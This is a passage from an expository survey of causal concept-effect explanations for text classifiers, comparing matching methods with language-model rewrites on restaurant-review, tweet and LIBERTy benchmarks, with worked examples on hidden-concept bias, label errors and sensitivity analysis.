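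On ordinary candidates, however, all five encoders are within 0.02 of each other, and Gat and colleagues call the differences insignificant. The careful ranking matters only when the candidate set contains near-copies, which are absent from a collection of real reviews.

The last row is the most useful for anyone who cannot use a language model. An encoder trained only on valid and invalid matches, all of them real reviews, has an L2 error of 0.66, a cosine distance of 0.52 and a norm difference of 0.38. With ChatGPT's texts included in training, the scores are 0.65, 0.52 and 0.38. Learned matching's lead over Approx on this benchmark therefore does not depend on generated counterfactuals.

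### Tweets on a different subject

The restaurant candidates come from the same source as the test reviews. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark to test whether matching still works when the candidates come from a different source. It uses 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, and the classifiers predict whether a tweet supports its subject, opposes it or is neutral. The target concepts are the writer's age, gender and job. Each is either unknown or has one of two values, such as farmer or professor for job.

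GPT-4 rewrote 70% of the tweets to suit invented writers. For example, it mentioned being out in the field to suggest that the writer was a farmer. Gat and colleagues assigned the writers so that concepts such as the writer's job correlated with the tweet's original stance. By their counts, about 52% of the tweets assigned to professors were originally supportive, compared with 8% of those assigned to farmers. GPT-4 also wrote the reference counterfactuals, so this benchmark has no human edits.

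For each test tweet, the candidate set contained only tweets about the other four subjects. A match should share the test tweet's subject, among other concepts, so no candidate could be a fully valid match. The table gives the error averaged over two classifiers, the three distances, and the results from using one and ten matches.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 |
| Propensity score | 0.66 |
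| Approx | 0.62 |
| Ordinary sentence encoder | 0.62 |
| Learned matching | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 0.39 |

The paper reports an average of 0.66 for Approx, but Approx's twelve individual scores average 0.62. Using 0.62, learned matching is ahead of both Approx and an ordinary encoder by 0.03.

Learned matching still comes first among the matching methods, but none of them does well. Its cosine distances are between 0.71 and 0.84, so its estimates are only slightly better than random numbers at predicting the direction of an effect. Even ChatGPT's distances are between 0.61 and 0.74. One of the two classifiers was trained on stance labels from GPT-4, which called 65% of the tweets neutral. The writer's age, gender and job had little effect on that classifier's output, and the direction of such small effects is hard to estimate by any method.

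ChatGPT's lead is also hard to interpret, because a related model from the same company wrote the references. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour ChatGPT. When they added the references to the candidate set, the error of learned matching fell to 0.10, much as it did for the restaurant reviews.

### Order-faithfulness and its theorem

Someone checking a hiring model may not need the exact effects of gender and experience, only to know which is larger. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it always gets this comparison right on average. Let S be the method's score for a concept change, and E its expected value over data sets. For any two changes,

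E[S(c₁ → c₁′)] > E[S(c₂ → c₂′)] exactly when CaCE(c₁ → c₁′) > CaCE(c₂ → c₂′)

Order-faithfulness also applies to methods that do not estimate changes in probability, because the scores can be on any scale. Gat and colleagues regard it as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Their experiments measure errors in the size and direction of effects, not order-faithfulness. Toker and colleagues later turned order-faithfulness into a score for individual inputs. They subtract one effect from another and do the same for the estimates. The score is the share of classes for which the two differences have the same sign.

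The theorem of Gat and colleagues states that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of concept changes. The proof depends on how they define an approximate counterfactual x̃. It is a text for which

f(x̃) = f(x′) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

where x′ is the true counterfactual input and ε is the error. Because the errors average zero, the expected output on the approximate counterfactuals equals the expected output under the intervention:

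E[f(x̃)] = E[f(x′)] = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)]

Doing the same for the old value c and subtracting gives the average concept effect. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and the expected values of unbiased estimates of two effects are in the same order as the effects.

The theorem shows that the order will be right if the errors from rewrites or matches average to zero. It does not show that they do, and all the difficulty is in that assumption.

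Biased matches can reverse the order of the estimated effects. In the example from the section on statistics, changing the food from bad to good adds 1.8 stars and changing the service adds 1.0. Suppose the matches for the food effect have the right service, but the matches for the service effect are drawn without regard to the food. The food estimate is then correct at 1.8, but the service estimate is the difference in average stars between good-service and bad-service reviews, which is 4.04 − 1.96 = 2.08. Service now appears to matter more than food, and averaging over several matches cannot correct this.

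Some biases don't change the order of two estimates, such as one that raises both by the same amount. In *TimeSAE*, a method for explaining time-series models, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption of zero average error with a limit on its size. They prove that the estimates keep two effects in the correct order if the limit is small enough. Roughly, if the average output under each change is off by at most 0.2 stars, two effects that differ by more than 0.4 stars stay in order. This condition is more realistic, but checking it requires knowing how large the errors are.

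Reber and colleagues found evidence that the errors from language-model rewrites do not average to zero. If a rewrite changed only the sentiment of an answer, changing the sentiment and then changing it back should restore the original distribution of a reward model's scores. Instead, the distribution shifted. They therefore compare two rewrites, which gives unbiased estimates if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the target property.

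A constant shift of this kind could change the order of two similar average effects if one concept is more unevenly distributed than the other. Under the definition used in the theorem, a review that already has the required value needs no rewriting. If every rewrite gains b stars from better spelling, the estimated effect is too high by b · [P(c) − P(c′)], where P is the share of reviews with each value. With a gain of 0.2 stars, the excess is 0.12 stars if 80% of reviews have bad service and 20% have good service, and zero if the shares are equal.

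The theorem's other half concerns methods that use only observed data, meaning the texts, f's outputs on them and the labels of the target concept. Gat and colleagues show that such a method can always be misled. Take two concepts whose effects on f differ by d, with the first larger. Add a hidden factor H that equals 0 exactly when the first concept has its old value, c₁, and define a new classifier:

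f*(x) = f(x) + 2d · [C₁ = c₁] − 2d · [H = 0]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. In the observed data the brackets always agree, so f* and f have identical outputs. But an intervention that changes the first concept leaves H alone. Its effect on f* is therefore 2d smaller than its effect on f, which puts it below the effect of the other concept. A method that sees only the observed data returns the same scores as before, in what is now the wrong order. (The published proof has the two signs reversed, which would enlarge the effect; swapping them repairs it.)

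The same construction also makes matching fail, although Gat and colleagues present the result as a contrast between causal and non-causal methods. Matching with an ordinary encoder fits their definition of a non-causal method, because it selects matches using only the texts and the target labels and then computes the estimate from f's outputs on those matches. Adding labels for the other concepts does not help, because H is not among them. Matches satisfy the theorem's assumption only if the labels and the text capture everything that influences both the target concept and f's output. A rewrite can do better in principle, because it lets the analyst run f on a combination of features that never occurs in the data.

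## Unlabelled and mislabelled concepts

Gat and colleagues designed the hidden factor in their proof to reverse the order of two effects. Ordinary unlabelled concepts cause the same kind of error on a smaller scale. Diners write about prices, portions and waiting times, which the 2022 benchmark does not label. Approx and the S-Learner also rely on a classifier to predict the four labelled concepts in each new review, and some of its predictions are wrong. Matching more closely on the recorded labels or using a larger candidate set fixes neither problem.

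### The bias from a hidden concept

Suppose f's output is the sum of two parts. One depends on the target concept C and the other labelled concepts z, and the other depends on a hidden concept H, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f = g(C, z) + γH

The number γ is the effect of H on f. Exact matching on z compares f's average output on reviews with C = c′ and on reviews with C = c. The difference is

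matching estimate = [g(c′, z) − g(c, z)] + γ · [P(H = 1 | c′, z) − P(H = 1 | c, z)]

The first bracket is the true effect, provided H does not depend on C. The rest is a bias called the hidden-feature error. It equals the effect of the hidden concept H on f times the difference in how often H occurs in the two groups.

Without any service labels, the estimated effect of food on the earlier classifier, f = 3 + 0.9F + 0.5S, has a bias of 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6 stars, the same as in the plain comparison of averages. Matching on ambiance and noise helps only if they help predict service. Otherwise the bias remains 0.6 stars however many matches the analyst uses.

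Matching on more labels can even increase the bias. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Long Story Short* that when the recorded variables predict the treatment (here, the target concept) well, little of the treatment's variation is left for estimating its effect, so omitted variables have more influence on the estimate. In a linear regression, if the recorded labels explain half of the variation in the target concept and are unrelated to H, adding them doubles the bias from H.

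### MCCE and its stand-ins

Gao and Chen showed mathematically in 2024 that missing concepts bias the estimated effects of the others. Their remedy, the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (MCCE), resembles an S-Learner with extra variables. It constructs "pseudo-concepts" from f's internal representations of the texts that are orthogonal to (linearly uncorrelated with) the observed concepts. A linear model then predicts f's output from the labels and the pseudo-concepts.

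The orthogonality prevents these stand-ins from removing any confounding. Suppose service has no labels but f's representation reveals it perfectly. The correlation between food and service is 0.6, so the part of service that is orthogonal to food is R = S − 0.6F. Substituting S = R + 0.6F gives

f = 3 + 0.9F + 0.5S = 3 + 1.2F + 0.5R

A regression on F and R fits f exactly, but it estimates the effect of food as 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 stars, the same as a regression on food alone. In least-squares regression, adding a variable that is uncorrelated with the existing ones doesn't change their coefficients. The stand-ins can therefore represent only the part of a hidden concept that was causing no bias.

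They can still make estimates for single reviews more accurate. Gao and Chen's version of the S-Learner subtracts f's actual output on x from the regression's prediction for the changed labels. In the example, the regression on food alone predicts 4.2 stars for every good-food review, so the estimated effect is 2.6 for a bad-food review with bad service and 1.6 for one with good service. The average error is 0.68 stars. Including R makes both estimates 2.4 and reduces the average error to 0.60, but the average effect is still 2.4.

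They used MCCE, Approx, the S-Learner and the input version of the causal proxy to explain BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3, hiding each of the benchmark's four concepts from these methods in turn. A lower ICaCE error for MCCE does not establish that it recovered the hidden concept, because predicting individual outputs more closely can also lower the error.

The L2 errors for BERT, 1.10 for the S-Learner and 1.52 for Approx, can't come from ordinary probabilities, since two lists of probabilities are never more than 1.41 apart. Subtracting the 2022 scores from them therefore doesn't show how much accuracy each method lost. Ratios allow a rough comparison. The S-Learner's error was 9% below Approx's in 2022, with labels for all four concepts, and is 28% below it here. This suggests that Approx loses more accuracy, although the change to the S-Learner may explain some of the difference. A larger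 loss for Approx would make sense because its single match has a random value of the hidden concept, which adds random error to the bias, while a regression averages over such differences.

A causal proxy model can detect the unlabelled concept in the original review, but it still learns the bias in its training pairs if those pairs are matched only on the three remaining labels.

### Using the text itself as a control

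An analyst could drop the orthogonality and match or regress on a representation of the whole text, hoping it captures the concepts without labels. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) bounds the bias that remains when an embedding, a list of numbers describing a text, replaces the full data. The bound is the product of two terms, one for each variable under study, that measure what the embedding misses about that variable. An embedding that captures everything relevant to f's output would therefore leave no bias of this kind.

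The last layer of f meets that condition but is useless as a control. Two reviews with the same last-layer representation have the same output, so every estimated effect would be zero. Less extreme representations cause a milder form of the poor overlap that also affects propensity scores computed from the whole text.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, describe this as a trade-off between fidelity (how well the representation predicts the outcome) and overlap. They study how one attribute of a text affects an outcome such as readers' reactions, with the rest of the text held to the same distribution. In one test, they simulated the number of "helpful" votes on Amazon reviews from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. They estimated one category's effect while controlling for between two and nine of the others.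 Adding categories worsened overlap but brought the estimates closer to the true effect, because on these data the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap.

Their second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the reference. The embedding from the language model MPNet had by far the worst overlap. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved the overlap, left fidelity about the same and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. However, all the estimates had wide confidence intervals that included zero, so we can't tell from this test which representation is best.

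### How strong a hidden concept would have to be

Instead of trying to recover the missing concept, a researcher can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. For a model in which the treatment has a constant effect, Chernozhukov and colleagues write the size of the bias as

|bias| = |ρ| · √[R_f · R_C / (1 − R_C)] · (s_f / s_C)

Here s_f and s_C are the standard deviations that remain in f's output and in the target label after accounting for the recorded concepts. R_f and R_C are the shares of that remaining variation that the hidden concept explains. The correlation ρ measures how closely the hidden concept's distortions of the two predictions are related. The researcher can estimate s_f and s_C from the data but has to judge R_f, R_C and ρ. Setting ρ to 1 gives the worst case.

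In the example with service hidden and food coded as 0 or 1, s_f is 0.4 stars and s_C is 0.5. Service explains all of the remaining variation in f and 36% of the variation in food, and ρ is 1. The formula gives √(0.36 / 0.64) × (0.4 / 0.5) = 0.6 stars, the same as the direct calculation.

The robustness value is the share of remaining variation that a hidden concept would have to explain, in both the target and the output, to reduce the estimate to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out that a confounder that explains less than this share of one must explain more of the other to do the same. The estimate of 2.4 stars has a robustness value of 91%, which is high because this invented classifier reacts to only two concepts. If f's remaining standard deviation were 1.2 stars instead of 0.4, the value would be 62%.

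It is hard to judge whether a hidden concept could explain 62% of the variation, so researchers compare it with recorded variables. For the Reddit posts, Lin and colleagues deleted word categories such as "exercise" and "healing" from their controls one at a time and measured how much explanatory power was lost each time. They also masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. A hidden variable as strong as the masked words would not have changed the sign of their estimate. The equivalent for the restaurant reviews would be to delete the service labels, see how much the estimated effect of food changes, and ask whether price could plausibly matter as much.

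Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for the effect of a concept on a classifier. It would be easier than in medicine, because the analyst can run f on new inputs. To measure how much a mention of high prices affects f's output, she can add or remove such a mention in each of a hundred reviews and compare the outputs. She can then label a few hundred more reviews for price to see how much the frequency of these mentions differs between the two groups. Multiplying the two numbers gives the bias without any judgement about explained variation, but this works only for concepts she has thought of.

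She cannot account for unknown concepts by treating the entire text as one hidden concept. The text completely determines f's output and almost completely determines the target label, so R_C is close to 1 and the upper bound on the bias becomes very large.

### When the labels are wrong

Abraham and colleagues report macro-F1 scores of 0.87 for concept classifiers based on BERT and 0.82 for those based on the LSTM. If 0.87 meant that 87% of labels were right, and mistakes were independent, only 57% of reviews would have all four labels right. Some of the mistakes are on texts that people also disagree about. Of five workers who read "The food was average, but the service was terrible", three judged the food negative, one judged it positive, and one couldn't tell.

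The next table shows what happens in the example when a classifier gets 10% of labels wrong at random and the analyst compares all reviews with the same predicted label for the other concept.

| Concepts with 10% wrong labels | Estimated effect of food | Estimated effect of service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Food | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Service | 2.08 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1.50 | 1.09 |

Errors in the target's own label shrink its effect, because each group then contains reviews that belong in the other. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, derived the amount. Let ε₀ be the share of reviews with the predicted new value that really have the old one, and ε₁ the share with the predicted old value that really have the new one. Among reviews with the same other properties,

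estimated effect = true effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

In the example, a 10% error rate in the labels shrinks the estimated effect by a third. Of 100 reviews with good service, 80 praise the food and 20 criticise it. The classifier wrongly marks eight of the 80 as criticism and two of the 20 as praise. The group labelled as criticising the food then has 26 reviews, of which eight (31%) actually praise it, while only 3% of the other group are mislabelled. The effect is therefore multiplied by 1 − 0.03 − 0.31, or about 0.67. If praise and criticism were equally common, the same error rate would shrink it by only 20%. Confounding makes label errors more damaging because it makes some combinations of concepts rare, and a few mislabelled reviews from a common combination can make up a large share of the group labelled as a rare one.

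Approx has the same problem. For a review that criticises both food and service, 31% of the apparent matches with good food and bad service actually criticise the food, so Approx's average estimate falls from 1.8 to 1.25 stars.

Pryzant and colleagues conclude that labelling errors are benign, weakening an estimated effect without reversing it, if the labels are better than chance, the effect has the same sign in all texts, and the analysis fully adjusts for the rest of the text. They prove that the bias can be arbitrarily large without that adjustment. When they tested their estimator on Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks, estimates could become unreliable once fewer than 80% of the labels were correct.

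Errors in a confounder's label have less predictable effects. When 10% of service labels are wrong, 31% of the good-food reviews labelled as bad service actually describe good service, compared with only 3% of the bad-food ones. This gap of 28 percentage points adds 0.28 stars to the estimated effect of food, so nearly half of the original confounding of 0.6 stars remains after adjustment. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes the same failure in training, where a text classifier that adjusts for a predicted confounder remains confounded by it. The direction of the bias depends on the signs of the confounder's associations with the concept and the outcome. In epidemiology, *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* shows that a badly measured confounder can push an estimate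 either away from zero or towards it.

The second row of the table shows both errors together. Mistakes in the food labels alone lower the estimated effect of food to 1.20 and raise that of service to 1.50, so service appears to matter more than food when it actually matters less.

These calculations assume that f does not share the label classifier's mistakes. Both might classify sarcasm such as "Great, another cold steak" as praise. The review would then be wrongly labelled as describing good food and also get a high predicted rating, so the estimate would shrink less than the formula predicts. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) calls errors related to the outcome in this way "differential". They are likely when both classifiers start from the same pretrained network, which can happen with the restaurant reviews.

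Label errors may do only modest harm in practice on that benchmark, since choosing sources by predicted labels barely raised the error of Wu and colleagues' hidden-state proxy. But that test covered only errors in the target label, and it used a method that averages over many sources.

### Correcting for label errors

An analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the shrinkage. In the example, dividing 1.20 by 0.67 restores the effect of 1.8. *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2018) uses a more general version called matrix adjustment. The method estimates the error rates from a small set of texts with true labels, separately for each combination of confounder and outcome, and uses them to reconstruct the true frequencies in a large set with only predicted labels. Because the rates can vary with the outcome, it also handles differential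 errors.

The correction divides by 1 − ε₀ − ε₁, so it becomes unstable as the labels' accuracy approaches chance. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to predict the missing variable without using the text, the errors were so large that they could not compute an effect. With three concepts to control for and five possible ratings, many combinations would also have too few checked reviews to estimate the error rate reliably.

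In the simulations of *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021), this kind of correction gave estimates within 0.05 of the true effect whenever the classifier for the confounder was more than 80% accurate, but a more accurate classifier did not always give a more accurate estimate. When the error rates are unknown, researchers can try a range of plausible values. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassified confounding variable* (2019) develops this approach for medical studies.

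Few researchers correct for these errors, even where the methods for doing so are well known. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis* reviewed studies that classify texts by machine and then analyse the labels. It found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only 19% stated that misclassified texts might introduce error, and almost none corrected for it. Studies that explain classifiers also seem to correct for it rarely. Matrix adjustment has no obvious counterpart for a single review, because its label is either right or wrong.

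Human labels for the candidate set are a simpler remedy, because the analyst can reuse them for every classifier and explanation. Abraham and colleagues paid 35 cents per ten examples. At that rate, five opinions on each of four concepts in 1,755 reviews would cost at most about $1,200. The analyst would still have to predict or check the labels of each new input.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) address both hidden confounders and noisy labels in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* by replacing each example's concept labels with the average labels of its class. This removes noise and any hidden influence unrelated to the class. They developed the method for concept bottlenecks and suggest using it with TCAV as well. On bird photographs with 312 labelled concepts, they found 112 that a network could predict better from the picture than from the species, which they interpret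 as a sign of noise or confounding.

The method works only if the hidden factor is independent of the class. If the hidden factor in restaurant reviews were price, expensive restaurants would have to receive the same star ratings as cheap ones. The method would also give every four-star review the same score for food, even one that praises the food and criticizes the service.

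## Matching against language-model rewrites on data with a known causal structure, 2026

On the restaurant reviews, language-model rewrites estimated concept effects much more accurately than any kind of matching. In January 2026, Toker and colleagues reported the opposite on LIBERTy, a benchmark published that July in the Findings of ACL, a computational-linguistics conference. Its reference effects come from generated texts rather than human edits. The team wrote equations that determine how a change in one concept affects the others, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turned the resulting values into texts.

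LIBERTy has three data sets, each with three classes:

- Workplace violence: a nurse answers questions from the personnel department, and f predicts no violence, verbal violence or physical violence.
- Disease detection: a patient describes symptoms in a forum post, and f chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza.
- CV screening: an applicant writes a personal statement, and f rates the applicant at one of three levels.

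The texts average more than 300 words, and each data set has seven or eight concepts, against four in the restaurant reviews.

### How a change becomes a counterfactual text

In the nurse interviews, gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and race is a number from 0 to 3. The department is 0 for family practice, 1 for intensive care, 2 for psychiatry and 3 for emergency care. It follows from this equation:

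department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise)

The noise is a random number that stands for everything else that affects where a nurse works.

One published interview is with James, an African American male nurse (race 0) who works in psychiatry. Suppose his noise value is 0.7. The sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, psychiatry. To make the nurse female, Toker and colleagues set gender to 0 and keep the noise value the same. The sum falls to 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual nurse works in intensive care. GPT-4o then writes an interview from the new values.

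The persona (a short list of facts about the writer) and the template (an outline of the text) also stay the same. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, meaning it always picks the most probable next word, so each set of inputs produces a single text.

The equations only have to define which text would have existed after the change, and they don't have to be true of the real world. Toker and colleagues argue that it is irrelevant whether gender really influences a nurse's department, because the explanation concerns f, and f may have learned real causes, invented ones or mere correlations.

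### How the reference differs from a human edit

A human editor asked to change James's gender would probably replace his name and leave him in psychiatry. Comparing f's outputs on the original and edited texts would give the direct effect of gender. LIBERTy's reference also includes the effect of the move to intensive care, so it measures the total effect.

Toker and colleagues write that GPT-4o, which is also one of the models they explain, reacts little to demographic concepts, probably because of its later training. Its ratings of CVs fit this conclusion, but in the nurse interviews, changing race shifts GPT-4o's three class probabilities by a total of 0.72 on average. This is about twice the figure for DeBERTa, a much smaller network trained on the interviews. Race influences the department in the equations, and GPT-4o reacts more strongly to the department than to any other concept,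 so much of the effect of race may be indirect, through the department.

Rewriting the whole text also changes details that no equation controls. In one pair of texts, James trained as a registered nurse before he found his calling as a licensed practical nurse, while his female counterpart trained as a practical nurse from the start because she wanted to begin work quickly. This difference is formally part of the counterfactual, since GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the data, but it is an accident of wording to someone who wants to know the effect of gender.

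Such accidents may account for most of the effects measured for Meta's Llama 3.1 in the nurse interviews. Its probabilities shift by a total of 0.21 to 0.23 whichever of the seven concepts changes. If the concepts themselves caused these shifts, the totals would probably differ more from one concept to another.

Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found 94% of the intended concept values on average, but only 85% in the CVs. When a CV does not reveal a value such as socioeconomic status, changing that value may alter little in the text except incidental wording.

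### Five kinds of match

Toker and colleagues set aside 500 texts per data set for the explanation methods. They tested five kinds of matching, all of which consider only candidates with the new value of the target concept and average over the best three. The methods differ in how they rank the candidates:

- ST Match uses the similarity of the texts according to a general sentence encoder.
- PT Match uses the similarity according to DeBERTa as its developers released it.
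- FT Match uses the similarity according to a DeBERTa network trained to predict the task label, such as the applicant's rating.
- Approx requires the same predicted labels for all other concepts, but accepts one mismatch if no exact match exists.
- ConVecs, a new method, joins the probabilities from all the concept classifiers into one list and compares the lists.

If a classifier gives an applicant a probability of 0.55 for a master's degree and 0.45 for a bachelor's, Approx treats the master's as certain. ConVecs instead selects candidates with similar predicted probabilities. It always returns the nearest candidates, which is useful here because there are only 500 texts for 3,456 possible combinations of concepts in a CV.

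The study left out Gat and colleagues' learned matching, the best matching method on the restaurant reviews, as outside its scope.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, generated the rewrites. The prompt names the concepts that influence the target and must stay fixed, and the concepts that the target influences and that may change. It does not give the equations.

### The reversal

The table gives the average of the L2 error, cosine distance and norm difference, over five explained models. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons between two concept changes in which the estimates have the right sign, so random signs would score about 0.5.

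| Method | Average error | Order-faithfulness | Violence, error | Disease, error | CVs, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | **0.34** | **0.74** | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| ST Match | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| PT Match | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini rewrites | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
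| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.65 | – |

The LEACE scores cover only the disease data and three of the models.

These errors can be compared with those of a tiny estimate in a random direction. Averaged over models and concepts, the absolute shifts in f's three probabilities after a change total about 0.5. Because the shifts themselves sum to zero, the length of the effect is between 0.61 and 0.71 times that total, or roughly 0.33. The tiny estimate would therefore have an L2 error and a norm difference of about 0.33 each and a cosine distance of about 1, which average about 0.55. The rewrites do no better than that. Approx and ConVecs are about 0.1 better, and only FT Match is much better.

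Matching also led when Toker and colleagues ranked whole concepts by their average importance to a model. FT Match ordered 78% to 88% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the data set, and ConVecs 75% to 88%. The rewrites ordered 77% correctly on the nurse interviews but 48% on the disease posts. ConceptSHAP, which divides f's accuracy among the concepts, ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly on each of the three data sets.

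### Why the rewrites lost

Toker and colleagues think language-model rewrites succeeded on the restaurant reviews because the reference texts were also edits, so methods could score well by imitating the editors. On LIBERTy, an estimate has to reflect the process that generated the data, which produced the real examples used in matching but not the rewrites.

If this were the main reason, rewrites should do worst where a change has many consequences that an editor would miss, but they do worst on the disease data, with an error of 0.67, where most changes have no such consequences. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion each influence headaches, and the other five symptoms influence nothing, so a small edit is the right counterfactual for most changes. In the CVs, gender, race and age influence education, which influences work experience, certificates and volunteering. The rewrites' error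 there is 0.52, and when the explained model is GPT-4o it is 0.43, lower than that of every matching method, including FT Match at 0.50.

Approx is further evidence against the explanation. It tries to hold every other concept fixed, including those that should change. In the CV equations, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education. A match with the same education therefore leaves out the whole of that effect, and only f's direct reaction to gender remains. Approx ignores consequences more strictly than the rewrites do, since their prompt allows for them, and it still has a lower average error. (The standard remedy would be to match only on concepts that the target does not influence, but none of the five methods does this.)

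Something more specific seems to have gone wrong with the disease posts. The order-faithfulness of the rewrites is 0.10 when Llama is the explained model and 0.31 when GPT-4o is, and choosing signs at random would score much higher. A rewrite that removes dizziness from a description of a migraine should at least move f's output in roughly the right direction.

The prompt may be the cause. Gemini is instructed to preserve whatever influences the concept being changed, and in these data the disease influences every symptom. If Gemini had to remove the dizziness but preserve the migraine, it may have strengthened other signs of migraine. This is a guess, because the published prompts are for the CV data, not the symptom data.

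Without the disease data, the rewrites average about 0.50, about the same as ST Match and PT Match and 0.06 worse than Approx and ConVecs. This still reverses the result on restaurant reviews, where the error of Gat and colleagues' rewrites was little more than half of Approx's, but the reversal is much smaller than with the disease data included.

Style could explain part of the remaining gap. GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the candidates and the reference counterfactuals, so a match always has the same general style as the reference. A Gemini rewrite mixes GPT-4o's style with Gemini's, and the mixture may affect the predictions of a classifier trained only on GPT-4o's prose.

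The evidence on style is mixed. On the CVs, the rewrites do best for the two models that received no training on GPT-4o's texts for this task, as expected under the style explanation, but on the disease posts they do worst for the same two models. A direct test would have Gemini rewrite each text without changing any concept and measure how much f's output changes. The double rewrites of Reber and colleagues, which compare two rewritten texts, would cancel much of any such change.

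Google has also released several stronger generations of models since Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did the rewriting. A newer model might make cleaner changes in a long text where one symptom affects several paragraphs. But even a perfect model would lack some of the information it needs, because the prompt does not include how strongly gender influences education in the invented equations.

The choice of prompt matters less. In a test on CVs with the three trained classifiers, Toker and colleagues compared four prompts, whose average errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.59. The prompt they adopted came third, at 0.57, although they describe it as the best. The prompt with the lowest error is called "Fix All", but its published wording tells Gemini that related concepts may need adjusting. The comparison therefore cannot show whether holding the consequences fixed lowers or raises the error.

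The two benchmarks differ in the length of the texts, their author, the rewriting model and the origin of the references, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Using GPT-4o edits of LIBERTy's texts as an alternative set of references would test the imitation explanation directly.

### The puzzle of FT Match

FT Match's success is surprising because a similar encoder, which Gat and colleagues had trained to predict star ratings, did no better than random matching on the restaurant reviews.

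Such a method can be expected to fail, because an encoder that learns only the label places texts with the same label close together. It may match a two-star review that describes a rude waiter with a two-star review that describes a friendly waiter and dreadful food. Because f gives both reviews about the same rating, the estimated effect of service is close to zero. The separate distances for BERT are consistent with this explanation. With one match, the rating-trained encoder has a lower L2 error than random matching (0.82 against 0.96), as small estimates often do, but a worse cosine distance (0.79 against 0.62) and norm difference (0.59 against 0.49).

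Toker and colleagues publish only the average of the three distances, so the same check is impossible for LIBERTy, but the sizes of the effects allow a different one. In the nurse interviews, a change shifts DeBERTa's probabilities by an average total of at least 0.6, so the typical effect has a length of 0.37 or more. Estimates close to zero would have an L2 error and a norm difference of at least that size, so the average of the three distances would be about 0.25 even if every direction were perfect. FT Match's average is 0.11, so its estimates cannot be close to zero.

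The encoder must therefore retain more than the label. Toker and colleagues plausibly suggest that it learns which features matter for the task. If gender, department and seniority occupy separate directions in its representation, and training stretches the directions that affect the label most, then the nearest female nurse will resemble James in the respects that matter. Training would then scale the concepts by importance, as King and Nielsen recommend. It is unclear why the encoder would keep the concepts separate in nurse interviews but merge them in restaurant reviews.

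The advantage also depends on which model FT Match explains. The next table gives average errors over the three data sets.

| Explained model | FT Match | ConVecs | Approx | ST Match | Gemini rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
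| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

FT Match's encoder is a DeBERTa network trained on the same label as the DeBERTa classifier, so it probably relies on much the same features. T5 and Qwen are different networks but were also trained on these data, while Llama and GPT-4o were only prompted. FT Match's lead over the best other method in the table falls from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for Llama. For a large model not trained on the task, the method does little better than a general sentence encoder. An encoder trained on f's predictions instead of the true labels might do better there.

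The error of 0.11 for DeBERTa on the nurse interviews is low enough that it should be checked. A method that uses only the original text cannot fully determine the counterfactual, because the text does not reveal the noise. For example, for a white man in psychiatry, the department equation moves his female counterpart to intensive care in slightly more than half of cases and leaves her in psychiatry in the rest. Yet the error is close to the 0.09 that Gat and colleagues reached on the restaurant reviews by adding the reference texts themselves to the candidate set.

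Toker and colleagues describe a search that starts from the original text, and nothing they write contradicts that. If it had started from the counterfactual text x′ instead, such low errors would be unsurprising, because the neighbours of x′ in a label-trained space would have nearly the same output as x′, especially when the encoder resembles f. A rerun by another group, with the three distances reported separately, would make the result much more secure.

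This question does not arise for Approx and ConVecs, whose errors have familiar sources. The concept classifiers label 90% of symptoms correctly. If their mistakes are independent, all seven labels are right in only 48% of disease posts. That may be why Approx is only modestly better than tiny random estimates on the data set where holding the other concepts fixed is closest to correct.

### Real cases as tests of self-explanations

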